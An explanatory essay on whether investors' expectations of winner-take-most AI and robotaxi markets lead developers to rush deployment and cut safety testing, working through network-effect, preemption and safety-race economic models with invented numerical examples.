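# Do investor expectations of winner-take-most AI markets push developers to cut safety corners?

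## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence and self-driving cars depend on investors for very large sums, and many of those investors expect one or a few companies in each field to take most of the profit. Critics argue that this expectation makes the technology more dangerous, because a company that hopes to be among the winners will release its product sooner, and test it less, than it otherwise would. The products are mainly chatbots and other general-purpose AI systems, and robotaxis, which are cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver. The most capable general-purpose systems come from a handful of "frontier laboratories" such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

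Venture capital is unusually concentrated. Fritjofsson and Sellers (2026), who are venture investors, count $300 billion of it in the first quarter of 2026, of which $188 billion went to four companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI, and Waymo, the robotaxi arm of Google's parent Alphabet. But this concentration doesn't show that investors expect only a few companies to win. Large models are expensive to train, so a laboratory might need $10 billion however many companies its backers expect to survive.

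*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the general form of the argument: AI development resembles a "winner-take-all" contest, the first firm to reach a key capability collects an outsized reward, and competitors therefore put speed ahead of safety testing. That is a claim about markets. The claim about investors is longer, and it holds only if four things are true together:

1. Investors expect a few winners to take most of the profit.
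2. That expectation reaches managers, through the money a firm can raise, the way it pays its executives, or control of its board.
3. Managers respond by deploying earlier or spending less on safety.
4. The result is more risk than the firms themselves would accept if there were no race.

The causal chain from investor expectations to cutting safety corners can break at any step. A founder who holds most of the votes can ignore impatient shareholders. A manager under pressure can hire more testers and keep the launch date. A firm can also launch early because its product was ready early, which adds no risk.

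### Terms

In a winner-take-most market, one or a few firms end up with most of the profit. The US robotaxi market would be one if two fleets made nearly all the profit while the other operators barely covered their costs.

First-mover advantage is the extra market share or profit that a firm keeps because it deployed before its rivals. A chatbot that has learned its users' habits over a year will keep some of those users even after a slightly better chatbot appears. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) define this advantage using a model of two developers. A firm that launches a safe product one period before its rival keeps a share *k* of the market, between a half and the whole, and its advantage is *k* − ½. A firm that keeps 70 per cent of the customers therefore has an advantage of 20 percentage points.

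The claim about investors requires both that a few firms will take most of the market and that being early helps a firm become, or remain, one of them. People often treat these two ideas as one. If the best robotaxi will win the market whenever it arrives, the market is winner-take-most, but firms still have no reason to hurry.

A firm cuts a safety corner when it deploys with less testing, fewer safeguards or less disclosure than it would choose if no rival could overtake it. For example, a robotaxi company cuts a corner when it drops three planned months of night-time tests because a competitor has announced a launch in the same city. This definition measures a firm against its own preference, so a company that never saw any point in night-time tests doesn't cut a corner by skipping them, even if it is reckless.

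External harm is the damage from an accident that the responsible firm does not pay for. If a chatbot helps a swindler empty someone's bank account and the developer pays nothing, the whole loss is external. Choi and colleagues write *D* for the damage to society and *L* for the firm's liability, so the external harm is *D* − *L*.

The last term, the joint-profit benchmark, is the deployment date or safety effort that rival firms would choose if they maximised their combined profit. For example, if a single owner of both Waymo and Tesla's robotaxi business would postpone a launch, then rivalry has brought that launch forward.

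Some invented figures show how the model's benchmark works. Suppose a safe product earns 1 unit of profit per period, the product has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, and an unsafe product costs its maker 5 units in liability. The expected payoff from launching now is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 in the first period. A single owner of both firms would launch at once, and so would two rivals, so competition changes nothing. If the liability is 12 instead, the expected payoff falls to 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3, and the single owner waits if a period of testing would reliably find the fault. If the two rivals launch anyway because each fears losing customers to the other, Choi and colleagues call the outcome a race to the bottom, meaning that both firms enter early although their combined profit would be highest if neither did.

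The benchmark measures what rivalry adds, not whether a launch is safe enough for everybody else. If liability is again 5 but the damage to society would be 40, the expected damage is 4, ten times the firm's expected first-period payoff. The single owner still launches at once, even though there is no race. The cause in that case is weak liability, and calmer investors would not prevent it.

### Other reasons to hurry

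In May 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote a letter to employees explaining why the company would replace its cap on investors' profits with ordinary shares. The letter, which OpenAI (2025) published, shows how motives mix. Altman wrote that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars, and might one day need trillions, to make its services widely available. He also wrote that people wanted to use AI far more than the company could supply, that the good it did would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude", and that OpenAI wanted "democratic AI" to win over "authoritarian AI". The need for capital could lead OpenAI to act on investors' wishes, but the other motives could make it hurry even without pressure from investors.

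Founders' ambition is one rival explanation. Someone who wants to be the person who built artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do most of the mental work that people do) will hurry even when spending their own money. Some evidence suggests that temperament matters less than one might think. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. Their unsafe choices followed the state of the race more than the level of risk or their own attitudes to risk. A laboratory game is very different from a company, but if people with no shareholders take more risks because of their position in a race, then unsafe behaviour in a race is not by itself evidence that shareholders caused it.

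Rivalry between states works the same way on a larger scale. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models countries racing to AGI, and in the model they always deploy earlier than a planner who cares about all of them would. In practice, this motive and the financial one occur together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) listed two obstacles to a slowdown: roughly 40 per cent of the stock market now depends on the AI story, and American laboratories and policymakers fear that stopping alone would hand the lead to China. An executive who cites China may be sincere, but it is also the more respectable of the two reasons to give in public.

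Ordinary product competition can also push developers to cut safety corners. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. This would be true even if ten firms shared the market equally forever, and companies in other industries, such as bakeries and airlines, face the same pressure. Competition can also favour safety, since some customers pay for reliability; CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that AI companies' choice of business model can raise or lower their customers' demand for safety. The investor claim holds only if the expected size of the final prize adds pressure beyond that of ordinary competition.

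Finally, managers may sincerely believe that early deployment is safer. A robotaxi executive who thinks the software already drives better than people do will expect each month of delay to lead to more road deaths. A chatbot developer may think that some faults only show up among real users. Choi and colleagues build that second belief into their model, in which testing before release may miss a fault but release always reveals whether the product is safe. Because early deployment also serves the managers' own interests, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether they sincerely believe it is safer.

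*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) tries to make this kind of separation mathematically. It divides the incentive to race into discounting (preferring earlier rewards to later ones), the hazard a firm leaves others to bear, and a contest part. Investors could plausibly enlarge the contest part, and a fund that must repay its own backers by a certain year could add to the discounting. The hazard part would remain even if every investor were infinitely patient.

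### The comparisons that would help

A fast launch alone therefore shows very little, because even the single owner in the example above would sometimes launch at once. A slow launch doesn't prove caution either. Choi and colleagues find that competition can also make firms wait too long, each hoping to learn from the other's accident. Evidence has to come from comparisons, and each link in the chain needs a different one.

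Evidence of investors' expectations comes from what they write and what they pay. Whether a few firms really will win is a separate question, since a mistaken belief can put as much pressure on developers as a correct one. Written statements are easy to find. Asianet Newsable reported that ARK Invest, an investment firm, expected robotaxis to make up about 90 per cent of Tesla's enterprise value by 2029, and that its analyst said Tesla was in a position "to dominate in the US". A partner at a venture firm, writing in Foundation Capital's *AI's winner-take-all era is over*, called a single winner "the prevailing assumption" about AI models but disputed it. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026), written after Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, described a contest between only two firms. Prices are harder to interpret, because a high price for one laboratory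 is just as consistent with a belief in an enormous market with many winners. It is more useful to compare the leader's value with the runner-up's, because if buyers expect the winner to take most of the profit, a small lead in the product should produce a large gap in value.

Overlapping holdings complicate this. At least 95 investors have put money into both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026), a practice that venture firms used to treat as a conflict of interest. Backing both makes sense for an investor who expects few winners and can't tell which companies they will be. Yet an investor with equal stakes in both gains nothing when one merely takes customers from the other, and loses if a hurried release damages the whole industry. That investor's interests are close to the joint-profit benchmark.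 So investors may well expect only a few winners and still have little reason to make their own companies race each other.

A natural way to test whether the belief influences managers is to compare the same firm under different funding. OpenAI announced the end of its profit cap in May 2025 and completed the change that October, with its nonprofit parent still in control (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). One could compare its release schedule, testing periods and safety budget before and after, but the models, the rivals and the demand all changed in the same months, so the effect of funding would be hard to isolate. Altman's stated reason for the change also doesn't fit a simple winner-take-most explanation. His letter said the cap suited a time when one AGI effort might dominate, but was a poor fit for a world with many strong companies. By his account, OpenAI uncapped its investors'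 returns when a single winner had come to seem less likely.

A better way to measure the effect on deployment and safety spending is to compare similar firms with different owners, such as a robotaxi company inside a rich parent and one that depends on repeated funding rounds. If investors matter, the second should launch with fewer test miles. But this comparison can miss the effect when the two firms are rivals. If investors hurry one company and the other, whose owner is patient, speeds up to keep pace, the two will look alike. A researcher would then conclude that ownership makes no difference, even though pressure from one company's investors hurried both. Comparing firms that don't compete for the same customers, because they operate in separate cities or product lines, would reduce this problem.

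Nobody can observe the last comparison, between the risk that firms run and the risk they would run without a race, so the available evidence is testimony. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that in July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading laboratories, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, asked the US government to help develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) found that AI executives increasingly believed they could not safely slow down on their own. People who ask for a limit on everyone, themselves included, are probably going faster than they would jointly choose. Their request may be partly self-interested. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, dean of the University of Chicago's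 Harris School of Public Policy, observes that firms may favour common rules because such rules relieve the pressure to keep pace with rivals. That reading supports the fourth link rather well, but leaves open whether the pressure comes from investors, China or pride.

### The opposing hypothesis

Investors might make firms more careful. A company whose product kills someone can lose lawsuits, customers and its licence to operate, which hurts its shareholders. For example, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, within weeks of a crash in 2023. Shareholders who foresee such losses will want the product tested. Winner-take-most beliefs could strengthen this effect, because a company that investors value for its expected profits in the 2030s could lose all of those profits after a single serious accident.

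Experts are divided. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts and collected their comments. One respondent predicts that market forces will push firms to release models even when they understand internally that great harm is probable. Another expects developers to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the 1979 American reactor accident, because they fear how the public and regulators would respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which is mostly about how things go wrong, also accepts that competition does not always reduce safety, since liability and the value of a reliable product can change the result.

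How well this discipline works depends on who pays for the harm. Investors have a financial reason to fear the liability *L*, but much less reason to fear the external harm *D* − *L*. They should therefore watch closely for a crash with a police report and a named victim, and less closely for harms that are slow, scattered or hard to trace. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue in the UChicago study that an AI catastrophe would hurt every firm, whichever one caused it, so a firm cannot protect its shareholders merely by being careful. On this reasoning, capital markets should restrain robotaxi companies better than frontier laboratories.

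The two hypotheses also predict different share price movements. If investors mainly reward speed, a developer's shares should fall when it postpones a launch for more testing, and fall only briefly after an accident. If investors mainly punish accidents, such a delay should barely lower the share price, while the loss in market value after an accident should last and exceed the fines and settlements.

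## When AI and robotaxi markets tip towards a few winners

An early lead is worth hurrying for if the market tips, meaning that a small lead grows into lasting dominance because size itself attracts more customers or lowers costs. The likelihood of tipping differs a good deal between chatbots and robotaxis, and between the separate parts of each business.

### How a small lead grows

The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out the mechanism in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), a working paper that led to his much-cited article *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, customers arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology improves as more people adopt it, so a customer who would otherwise choose A takes B if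 B is far enough ahead in adoption.

Suppose A and B are two new chatbots. Programmers value A 2.5 points more than B, novelists value B 2.5 points more than A, and each customer a chatbot already has adds 1 point to its value for everyone. While neither chatbot leads by more than two customers, programmers buy A and novelists buy B, so A's lead rises or falls depending on who comes next. Once A leads by three, its 3 extra points outweigh the novelists' preference for B. Novelists then buy A too, so its lead keeps growing and nobody buys B again.

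A's lead therefore changes like the score in a coin-tossing game that ends at +3 or −3. A wins half the time from a tie, with probability 4/6 when it leads by one customer, and with probability 5/6 when it leads by two. It takes nine customers on average to decide the winner, though a quarter of the time the first three are enough. Neither chatbot is better. Someone who knew everybody's tastes, but not the order in which people would arrive, could predict that one chatbot would take the market but not which one.

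The result depends on the chatbots continuing to improve. If each stopped improving after gaining 2 points, no lead could outweigh a preference worth 2.5, and both would stay in the market. Arthur notes that technologies can share a market when the gains from use run out.

He also assumes that nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut the price of B to win back the novelists. But companies do own chatbots. In the example, the first customer raises A's chance of winning from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain worth $100 million if the winner earns $600 million. An owner who believed this would be willing to give the product away, and might launch it unfinished to stop that customer going to a rival. Stephen Margolis and a co-author, critics of the early research on network effects, argue that ownership and contracts often solve the problems that economists attribute to such effects. If so, the outcome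 depends less on chance than it does in the model, and more on the money available to buy early customers.

Expectations can also tip a market. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, Katz and Shapiro (1985) studied products that, like telephones, become more valuable to each user as others join. In their model, customers must choose before they know how large each network will be, and there can be several outcomes in which their guesses turn out to be right.

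Some invented figures that fit their equations show why. Two firms sell messaging services that cost nothing to run and can't exchange messages with each other. The most eager customer would pay $10 for a service with no other users, and each further million people would pay $1 less than the million before (so some join only because others are on the network). A network of 7 million users adds $11 to the service's value for everyone on it, and a network of 12 million adds $14. If people expect the firms to split the market evenly, each firm does best by serving 7 million customers at $7, and earns $49 million. If they expect the first firm to get every customer, it serves 12 million at $12 and earns $144 million. The second firm would have to pay people $2 each to join its empty network, so it stays out, as people expected. The products, costs and tastes are the same in both cases, and only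 the expectations differ. If the services could exchange messages, the users would form one network, and only an even split would be possible.

### Possible sources of tipping in AI

Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in detail in *Concentrating Intelligence* that the market for large AI models could tip, as the markets for search and social media did. They concede that network effects are much smaller for these models, since a ChatGPT user gains almost nothing when a neighbour joins. The messaging example therefore fits chatbots poorly. It would fit better if chatbots became platforms for other companies' software. OpenAI took a step in that direction in November 2023, when it let outsiders build custom versions of ChatGPT.

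User data is the more popular explanation. More users give a company more conversations to learn from, which should improve its model and attract more users. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright think this loop is usually weaker than a network effect. In *Data-enabled learning* (2021), they point out that a challenger can buy data or write a better algorithm, whereas a challenger to a telephone network has to win over its subscribers. Companies also tend to run out of new things to learn from the data. A smart thermostat learns its owner's habits quickly, which helps explain why Nest, the first company to make one, soon faced strong competitors. In Arthur's model, this kind of levelling off lets both technologies survive.

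The history of chatbots supports Hagiu and Wright. Manne and Auer (2024), in *From Data Myths to Data Reality*, observed that Google, Meta and Amazon had not managed to outcompete OpenAI despite holding enormous amounts of data. User data has probably become less important since then. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, explain that laboratories now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. This requires a large supply of good problems and virtual environments to practise in, which a popular chatbot doesn't provide. However, ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, points out that few economists have measured data network effects directly, so the case against them is based mostly on theory and a few examples.

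AI research itself creates a potentially stronger feedback loop, because a laboratory with better models can use them to build the next ones faster. Korinek and Vipra argue that this could let the leader pull steadily further ahead, provided that progress doesn't become harder too quickly. When they wrote, AI produced more than a quarter of Google's new code, and it now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. The effect depends on how much better the leader's tools are than those its rivals can use. If better tools make the leader's research 10 per cent faster than a rival's, its lead grows by a little over a month each year. Selling its best model to the public narrows the gap in tools, so a laboratory that kept its strongest model to itself would benefit most. This loop could produce a single dominant company even if all the other loops were weak, and it is the hardest for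 outsiders to measure.

Training costs could also make AI a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Training a model costs the same however many people use it. Goldstein and Salib give rough figures for OpenAI: perhaps $1 billion to train a leading model, about $5 billion to run it for users, and more than $10 billion in revenue. If those were the figures for a whole market, one company could serve it for $6 billion, while two would spend $7 billion because each would train its own model. That market would strictly be a natural monopoly, but the second firm would add only a sixth to the total cost, and both could make money. If training cost $4 billion, two firms would spend $13 billion to share revenue of about $10 billion, and only one could survive.

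The important number is the cost of training relative to the size of the market, and both are growing. The computing power that laboratories use to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year for fifteen years, according to INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of Korinek and Vipra's research. Korinek and Vipra think rising costs helped cause the takeovers of three smaller developers, Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai, but they don't claim to know whether costs or expected profits will grow faster.

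Goldstein and Salib's better argument is that followers can match a leader's model for much less money. The cost of training a model to a given standard halves roughly every eight months, so a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $125 million in two years. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, trained its V3 model for just over $5 million in late 2024. That sum leaves out earlier research, but V3 was far better than GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. DeepSeek also published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so anyone could run it. High training costs therefore limit how many companies can have the best model, but they do little to protect a company selling last year's model. Followers do need to learn the leaders' methods, and Korinek and Vipra note that laboratories became more secretive about these after ChatGPT appeared.

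Switching costs work differently, because they help a company keep customers but not win new ones. *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (Hagiu, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT Enterprise, where a business's customised model improves as its employees use it, but the improvements benefit only that business. New customers gain nothing from them and can choose freely, so the first mover has an advantage but the market doesn't tip. Hagiu and Wright find that switching costs and learning from other users' data are most powerful together. Their *Data-enabled learning* shows that when switching is costly and each customer's data improves the product for others, customers may all stay with the leader because each expects the others to stay, even if everyone would be better off moving.

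Expectations may matter most in AI when laboratories raise money, with investors playing the role that customers play in the messaging example. A laboratory that investors expect to win can raise more money, buy more chips and hire better researchers, who choose employers partly for their computing power. This makes the laboratory more likely to win. But investors have also backed challengers. In 2017 Google had the money and the computers, and its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, yet investors still went on to fund OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding. Funding on this scale has kept several laboratories in the race, but has made it very hard for companies without it to join.

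### Robotaxis

Data is worth more to a robotaxi company than to a chatbot developer, because rare events matter more. In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright give the example of a dust storm. A driving system may need only a moderate amount of data to become 90 per cent accurate, and far more to get from 99 to 99.99 per cent, but a company can't remove the human driver without that last improvement. The returns to data therefore stay high for much longer than for a thermostat. They probably fall once several companies are safe enough to operate, since passengers are unlikely to notice the difference between two very low accident rates. If so, data delays the second and third entrants, possibly for years, but doesn't shut them out.

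Fleet density is the closest thing robotaxis have to a network effect. With more cars in a city, the nearest free one is closer, which attracts riders, whose fares pay for more cars. But the benefit shrinks quickly. If 100 free cars are scattered at random over 100 square kilometres, the nearest is on average half a kilometre away, or two minutes at 15 kilometres an hour. It takes 400 cars to reduce that to one minute and 1,600 to reduce it to 30 seconds. A company with a quarter of the leader's cars is therefore at a serious disadvantage when both fleets are small, but the disadvantage nearly disappears as they grow. The benefit is also local, because cars in Phoenix don't shorten waits in Miami. A small city might have room for only one or two fleets, while a large one supports several.

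Mapping and permits give a company a limited head start. Waymo maps a city in detail before it opens there, but a rival that works the same way can still enter by paying for its own map. Tesla tries to manage without such maps. In California, a company needs permission from both the motor vehicle department and the utilities commission before it can charge for driverless rides. The first company to get both permissions has the city to itself for a while. The advantage becomes permanent only if the authorities limit the number of operators, as many cities once did with taxi licences.

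Development cost more strongly favours a few large developers. A company must pay for the driving software before it earns anything from passengers, and can then spread the cost over every city it enters. These developers needn't run all the taxis, though. They could license their software to many local operators, much as Mobileye sells driver-assistance systems to carmakers.

### Ride-hailing as an earlier test

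Investors in the 2010s reasoned similarly about companies such as Uber. They expected more drivers to shorten waits, shorter waits to attract more riders, and the fastest-growing company to dominate the market, which seemed to justify years of subsidised fares.

They were partly right, since most places ended up with very few large ride-hailing companies. But winning in one country did little to help a company in another. Uber, the industry's best-known firm, sold its Chinese business to Didi in 2016 and its South-East Asian business to Grab in 2018. In the United States, Lyft survived as a smaller rival. Profits also came slowly, and Uber didn't report a full-year operating profit until 2023. One reason is that drivers could work for two companies at once and riders could compare prices on their phones in seconds. Goldstein and Salib argue more generally that even markets with strong network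 effects can stay competitive when customers can easily switch or use several products.

Ride-hailing stayed competitive because drivers and riders could both use several apps. Robotaxi operators own their cars, so a rival can't attract them by paying more, as it could with drivers. Riders can still use several apps, though they may not need to. In 2025, Waymo began offering rides through Uber's app in Austin and Atlanta. If most people book through shared apps, a new fleet can reach riders without first building its own following.

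### The AI market so far

GPT-4 had a clear technical lead in the autumn of 2023. About a year later, according to Korinek and Vipra, 16 laboratories had models that beat its original version. The best models had also become close substitutes. The gap between the two highest-ranked models in November 2024 implied that users comparing their answers would prefer the leader's about 55 per cent of the time. Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all had a plausible claim to the best model at some point. Leads in quality have lasted months, and first place was still changing hands in the autumn of 2026.

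Early release seems to have given OpenAI a lead in customers that has outlasted its technical lead. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, over three years after its release, and Korinek and Vipra attribute OpenAI's large share of users to its being first. By March 2026 OpenAI's revenue had passed an annual rate of $25 billion, though Anthropic was catching up. Rivals have still grown, partly because customers want different things. Someone may prefer Claude for writing code and ChatGPT for mathematics, and Goldstein and Salib think many customers will keep paying for both.

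Prices have fallen steeply. During 2025, OpenAI's price for a million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text, often a word) fell from $10 for its o3 model to $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. In late 2024, many observers thought the leading laboratories were barely covering the cost of running their models, as one would expect if none of them had much power over prices. Falling prices alone would not show that laboratories lack this power, because costs could have fallen too, leaving profit margins unchanged.

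Goldstein and Salib conclude from evidence like this that the industry is not heading for monopoly. Korinek and Vipra read the same competition differently. Many digital platforms also went through years of heavy losses and fierce rivalry before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits, and the hope of those profits had drawn many of the companies in. Competition today is therefore compatible with either outcome. How quickly followers catch up is better evidence, because it affects whether a survivor could keep its prices high. *Contested Ground* (2025), a study by an economic consultancy, identifies another difference from the earlier platforms. They could offer their services free because an extra user cost them almost nothing, whereas every chatbot answer adds to the bill for computing power.

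Even very large revenues might not bring investors good returns. Goldstein and Salib describe a 2045 scenario in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, but competition holds their margins to 1 per cent. Each would make $100 billion a year in profit, roughly what Apple or Google can earn today, and the investors who funded the technology would have done badly.

### Where tipping is likely, and why belief is enough

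In AI, the market for developing the best models looks most likely to tip, because training costs are rising and better models speed up research. Three or four companies already dominate it. The market for slightly older models looks least likely to tip, because followers can copy them cheaply. Customised systems for businesses fall in between, since existing customers may be slow to leave but any seller can compete for new ones. Among robotaxi companies, a few firms will probably come to dominate the development of driving software. Individual cities may tip too, particularly small ones, but judging by ride-hailing, dominance in one city won't automatically spread to the next.

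A mistaken belief that a market will tip can still hurry developers, because investors commit their money years before anyone knows whether it will, and managers choose launch dates during those years. In the chatbot example, an investor who thinks value keeps rising with every customer will see the first one as worth $100 million. If the improvement stops after two customers, the market never tips and the first customer is worth only the price of a subscription. The company may already have launched early by the time anyone finds out.

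Investors' belief that there will be one winner may make the market less likely to tip towards one. If they disagree about which company will win, they will fund several rivals generously, and each will then have the money to match the others' models and prices.

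## How a prize for being first brings deployment forward

A company that hopes to be first can't safely wait for the date that suits it best, because a rival can launch a day earlier to beat it. Economists call this preemption. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, worked out how much earlier two competing firms launch because of it.

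### Two firms and a falling cost

Their model has no accidents, and the only drawback of launching early is the higher cost. In an invented example, two robotaxi companies are deciding when to open in a city where the service will run for 20 years from today. The first to open earns $20 million a year until the second opens, after which each earns $5 million a year. Opening today would cost $258 million. The cost falls by $30 million a year for the first six years and by $12 million a year for the next four, then stays at $30 million.

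The second company does best by opening in year 10. Until then, each year of delay saves it at least $12 million and costs it only $5 million. It ends up with $20 million, ten years of shared profit minus the cost of opening.

If nobody could overtake it, the first company would open in year 6. Before then, a year's delay saves $30 million and loses $20 million, so waiting pays. After that, a year's delay saves only $12 million, so waiting no longer pays. Opening in year 6 costs $78 million and brings in $130 million, so the company makes $52 million.

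Both companies would rather open first and make $52 million than open second and make $20 million. If one plans to open in year 6, the other can open in year 5 and make $42 million. The first would then do better to open in year 4 and make $32 million, and so on. The undercutting stops shortly before year 3, when the leader makes only $20 million, the same as the follower. Neither company opens earlier than that, because coming second would pay more. Rivalry has brought the launch forward by more than three years and eliminated the extra $32 million the leader would have made by opening in year 6.

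The result depends on each company's ability to respond to the other's plans. Jennifer Reinganum's earlier paper, *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981), also models firms that weigh a falling cost against the profit they lose to a rival, but these firms commit to their dates in advance. If the companies in the example did the same, one could commit to year 6 and the other to year 10, and the leader would keep its $52 million.

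The prize must also be large enough to justify the cost of hurrying. Fudenberg and Tirole find that if the gain from adopting before a rival is small, both firms can wait and adopt late. If a company alone in the city earned $6 million a year instead of $20 million, opening a year early would cost at least $12 million to gain $6 million, and both companies would wait until year 10. Fudenberg and Tirole also show that the leader's extra profit can persist when more than two firms compete.

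Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues argue in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a firm with a tiny head start can sometimes make its rivals give up, which would leave it free to slow down. Whether the rivals give up depends on whether they can leapfrog the leader. AI laboratories have overtaken one another repeatedly, so those behind have a reason to keep going, and the leader can't slow down without risking its lead.

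### Adding the risk of an accident

Choi and colleagues use a similar contest to study safety. Two identical firms each have a new technology and can release it in the first of two periods or hold it back for testing. An unsafe product causes an accident in the period of its release, and the firm then withdraws it. A safe one earns 1 unit of profit per period if it has the market to itself. The outcome depends on six numbers:

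- λ is the probability that a firm's technology is unsafe.
- *L* is what an accident costs a firm that has the whole market.
- β is the accuracy of testing, meaning the chance that a test catches an unsafe product. Tests never condemn a safe one.
- ρ is the correlation between the firms' risks. At 0 they are independent, and at 1 the two products are either both safe or both unsafe.
- *k* is, as before, the market share that a firm keeps after launching a safe product one period before its rival.
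- δ is the weight that firms put on second-period profit.

Firms that launch together split the market equally, and each pays half of *L* if its own product is unsafe.

The simplest case is perfect testing (β = 1), where a firm that waits always finds any fault. Let λ = 0.1, *L* = 10, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 1. A firm that launches early and alone expects 0.9 in first-period profit and 1.0 in liability, so its expected loss is 0.1. A single owner of both firms would therefore wait.

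Competing firms have another reason to launch, which is to take customers from each other in the second period. That matters only if both products turn out to be safe, since otherwise the two never meet in the market. The probability that both are safe is (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ), or 0.855. The expected gain from preemption is therefore 0.855(*k* − 0.5). The model gives these expected profits for each firm over the two periods:

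| *k* | Both launch early | Launches early alone | Waits while the rival launches | Both wait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.4225 | 0.5435 | 0.3015 | 0.4725 | Both launch early |
| 0.60 | 0.4225 | 0.4580 | 0.3870 | 0.4725 | Both launch early or both wait |
| 0.55 | 0.4225 | 0.4153 | 0.4298 | 0.4725 | Both wait |

At *k* = 0.7, the gain from preemption is 0.171, which outweighs the loss of 0.1. If the rival waits, a firm earns 0.5435 by launching and 0.4725 by waiting. If the rival launches, it earns 0.4225 by launching and 0.3015 by waiting. Launching pays more in both cases, so both firms rush, and each earns 0.4225 instead of the 0.4725 it would have earned if both had waited. Neither gets the first-mover advantage, because they launch together. The public faces a 14.5 per cent chance that at least one of the products is unsafe, whereas the tests would have caught every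 fault if both firms had waited.

At *k* = 0.6 the gain is only 0.0855, so launching alone isn't worthwhile. But if the rival launches, a firm earns more by launching too (0.4225) than by waiting (0.3870). The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both firms rush and one where both wait, because in either case neither firm would gain by changing only its own decision. Choi and colleagues call the rush here a race driven by the "fear of missing out". Both firms would prefer to wait, but each will wait only if it trusts the other to, so a rumour about a rival's launch date could be enough to start the race.

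At *k* = 0.55 the gain is about 0.043, and both companies wait. With these figures, a race is certain when *k* is above about 0.617 and impossible when it is below about 0.558. A company can therefore rush without expecting anything close to a monopoly.

These thresholds depend heavily on how firms share the cost of accidents. A rival's launch makes rushing more attractive because it halves a firm's expected first-period loss, from 0.1 to 0.05. This assumption is reasonable if liability rises with the number of customers, but less so if one bad crash leads a regulator to suspend the company's permit. If an accident cost each firm the full 10 regardless of market share, each would lose 0.0775 if both rushed at *k* = 0.7, so one would launch early and the other would wait.

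Choi and colleagues also find that similar technologies make a race more likely, because two similar products are more likely to both be safe and so compete later. They point out that most leading language systems derive from a small set of models and may share the same faults. But similarity has little effect in this example. Raising ρ from 0 to 1 increases the probability that both products are safe from 0.81 to 0.9, and lowers the value of *k* at which a race becomes certain from 0.623 to 0.611. The effect is larger for riskier technologies. If each product had a 50% chance of being unsafe, the same change would raise the probability that both were safe from 0.25 to 0.5.

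### When investors overestimate the prize

Suppose the true value of *k* is 0.55, but both companies' investors believe it is 0.7 and the managers act on that belief. Both companies launch early. On average, each makes about 11 per cent less profit than it would have made by waiting, and the public bears the same 14.5 per cent risk as it would if *k* were really 0.7.

Investors could go on mistakenly believing that *k* is 0.7 through repeated product launches. Because the companies launch together, neither competes as a latecomer, so investors never see how much of the market a latecomer could win.

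If only one company's investors are mistaken, the result depends on how mistaken they are. When the true *k* is 0.55, a well-informed rival still does better to wait. It earns 0.4298, while the company that launches early earns 0.4153, and if both products are safe, investors find out how small the advantage of being first was. But when the true *k* is 0.6, the well-informed rival does better to launch early too. One company's overoptimistic investors then cause both companies to race, even though the rival's investors understood the market correctly.

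### When firms wait too long

Competition can also delay a launch. Imagine that the two products share every fault (ρ = 1), so that one firm's accident tells the other all it needs to know. Let the tests catch only 80 per cent of faults, and let λ = 0.12 and *k* = 0.55, with *L* and δ as before. The same equations now give a different pattern:

| | Rival launches early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
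| Firm launches early | 0.280 | 0.164 |
| Firm waits | 0.396 | 0.224 |

Each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does. If the rival launches, the firm that waited learns whether its own product is safe without launching it. If the rival waits, launching first means taking all the risk alone. So both wait and earn 0.224, though each would earn 0.280 if both launched.

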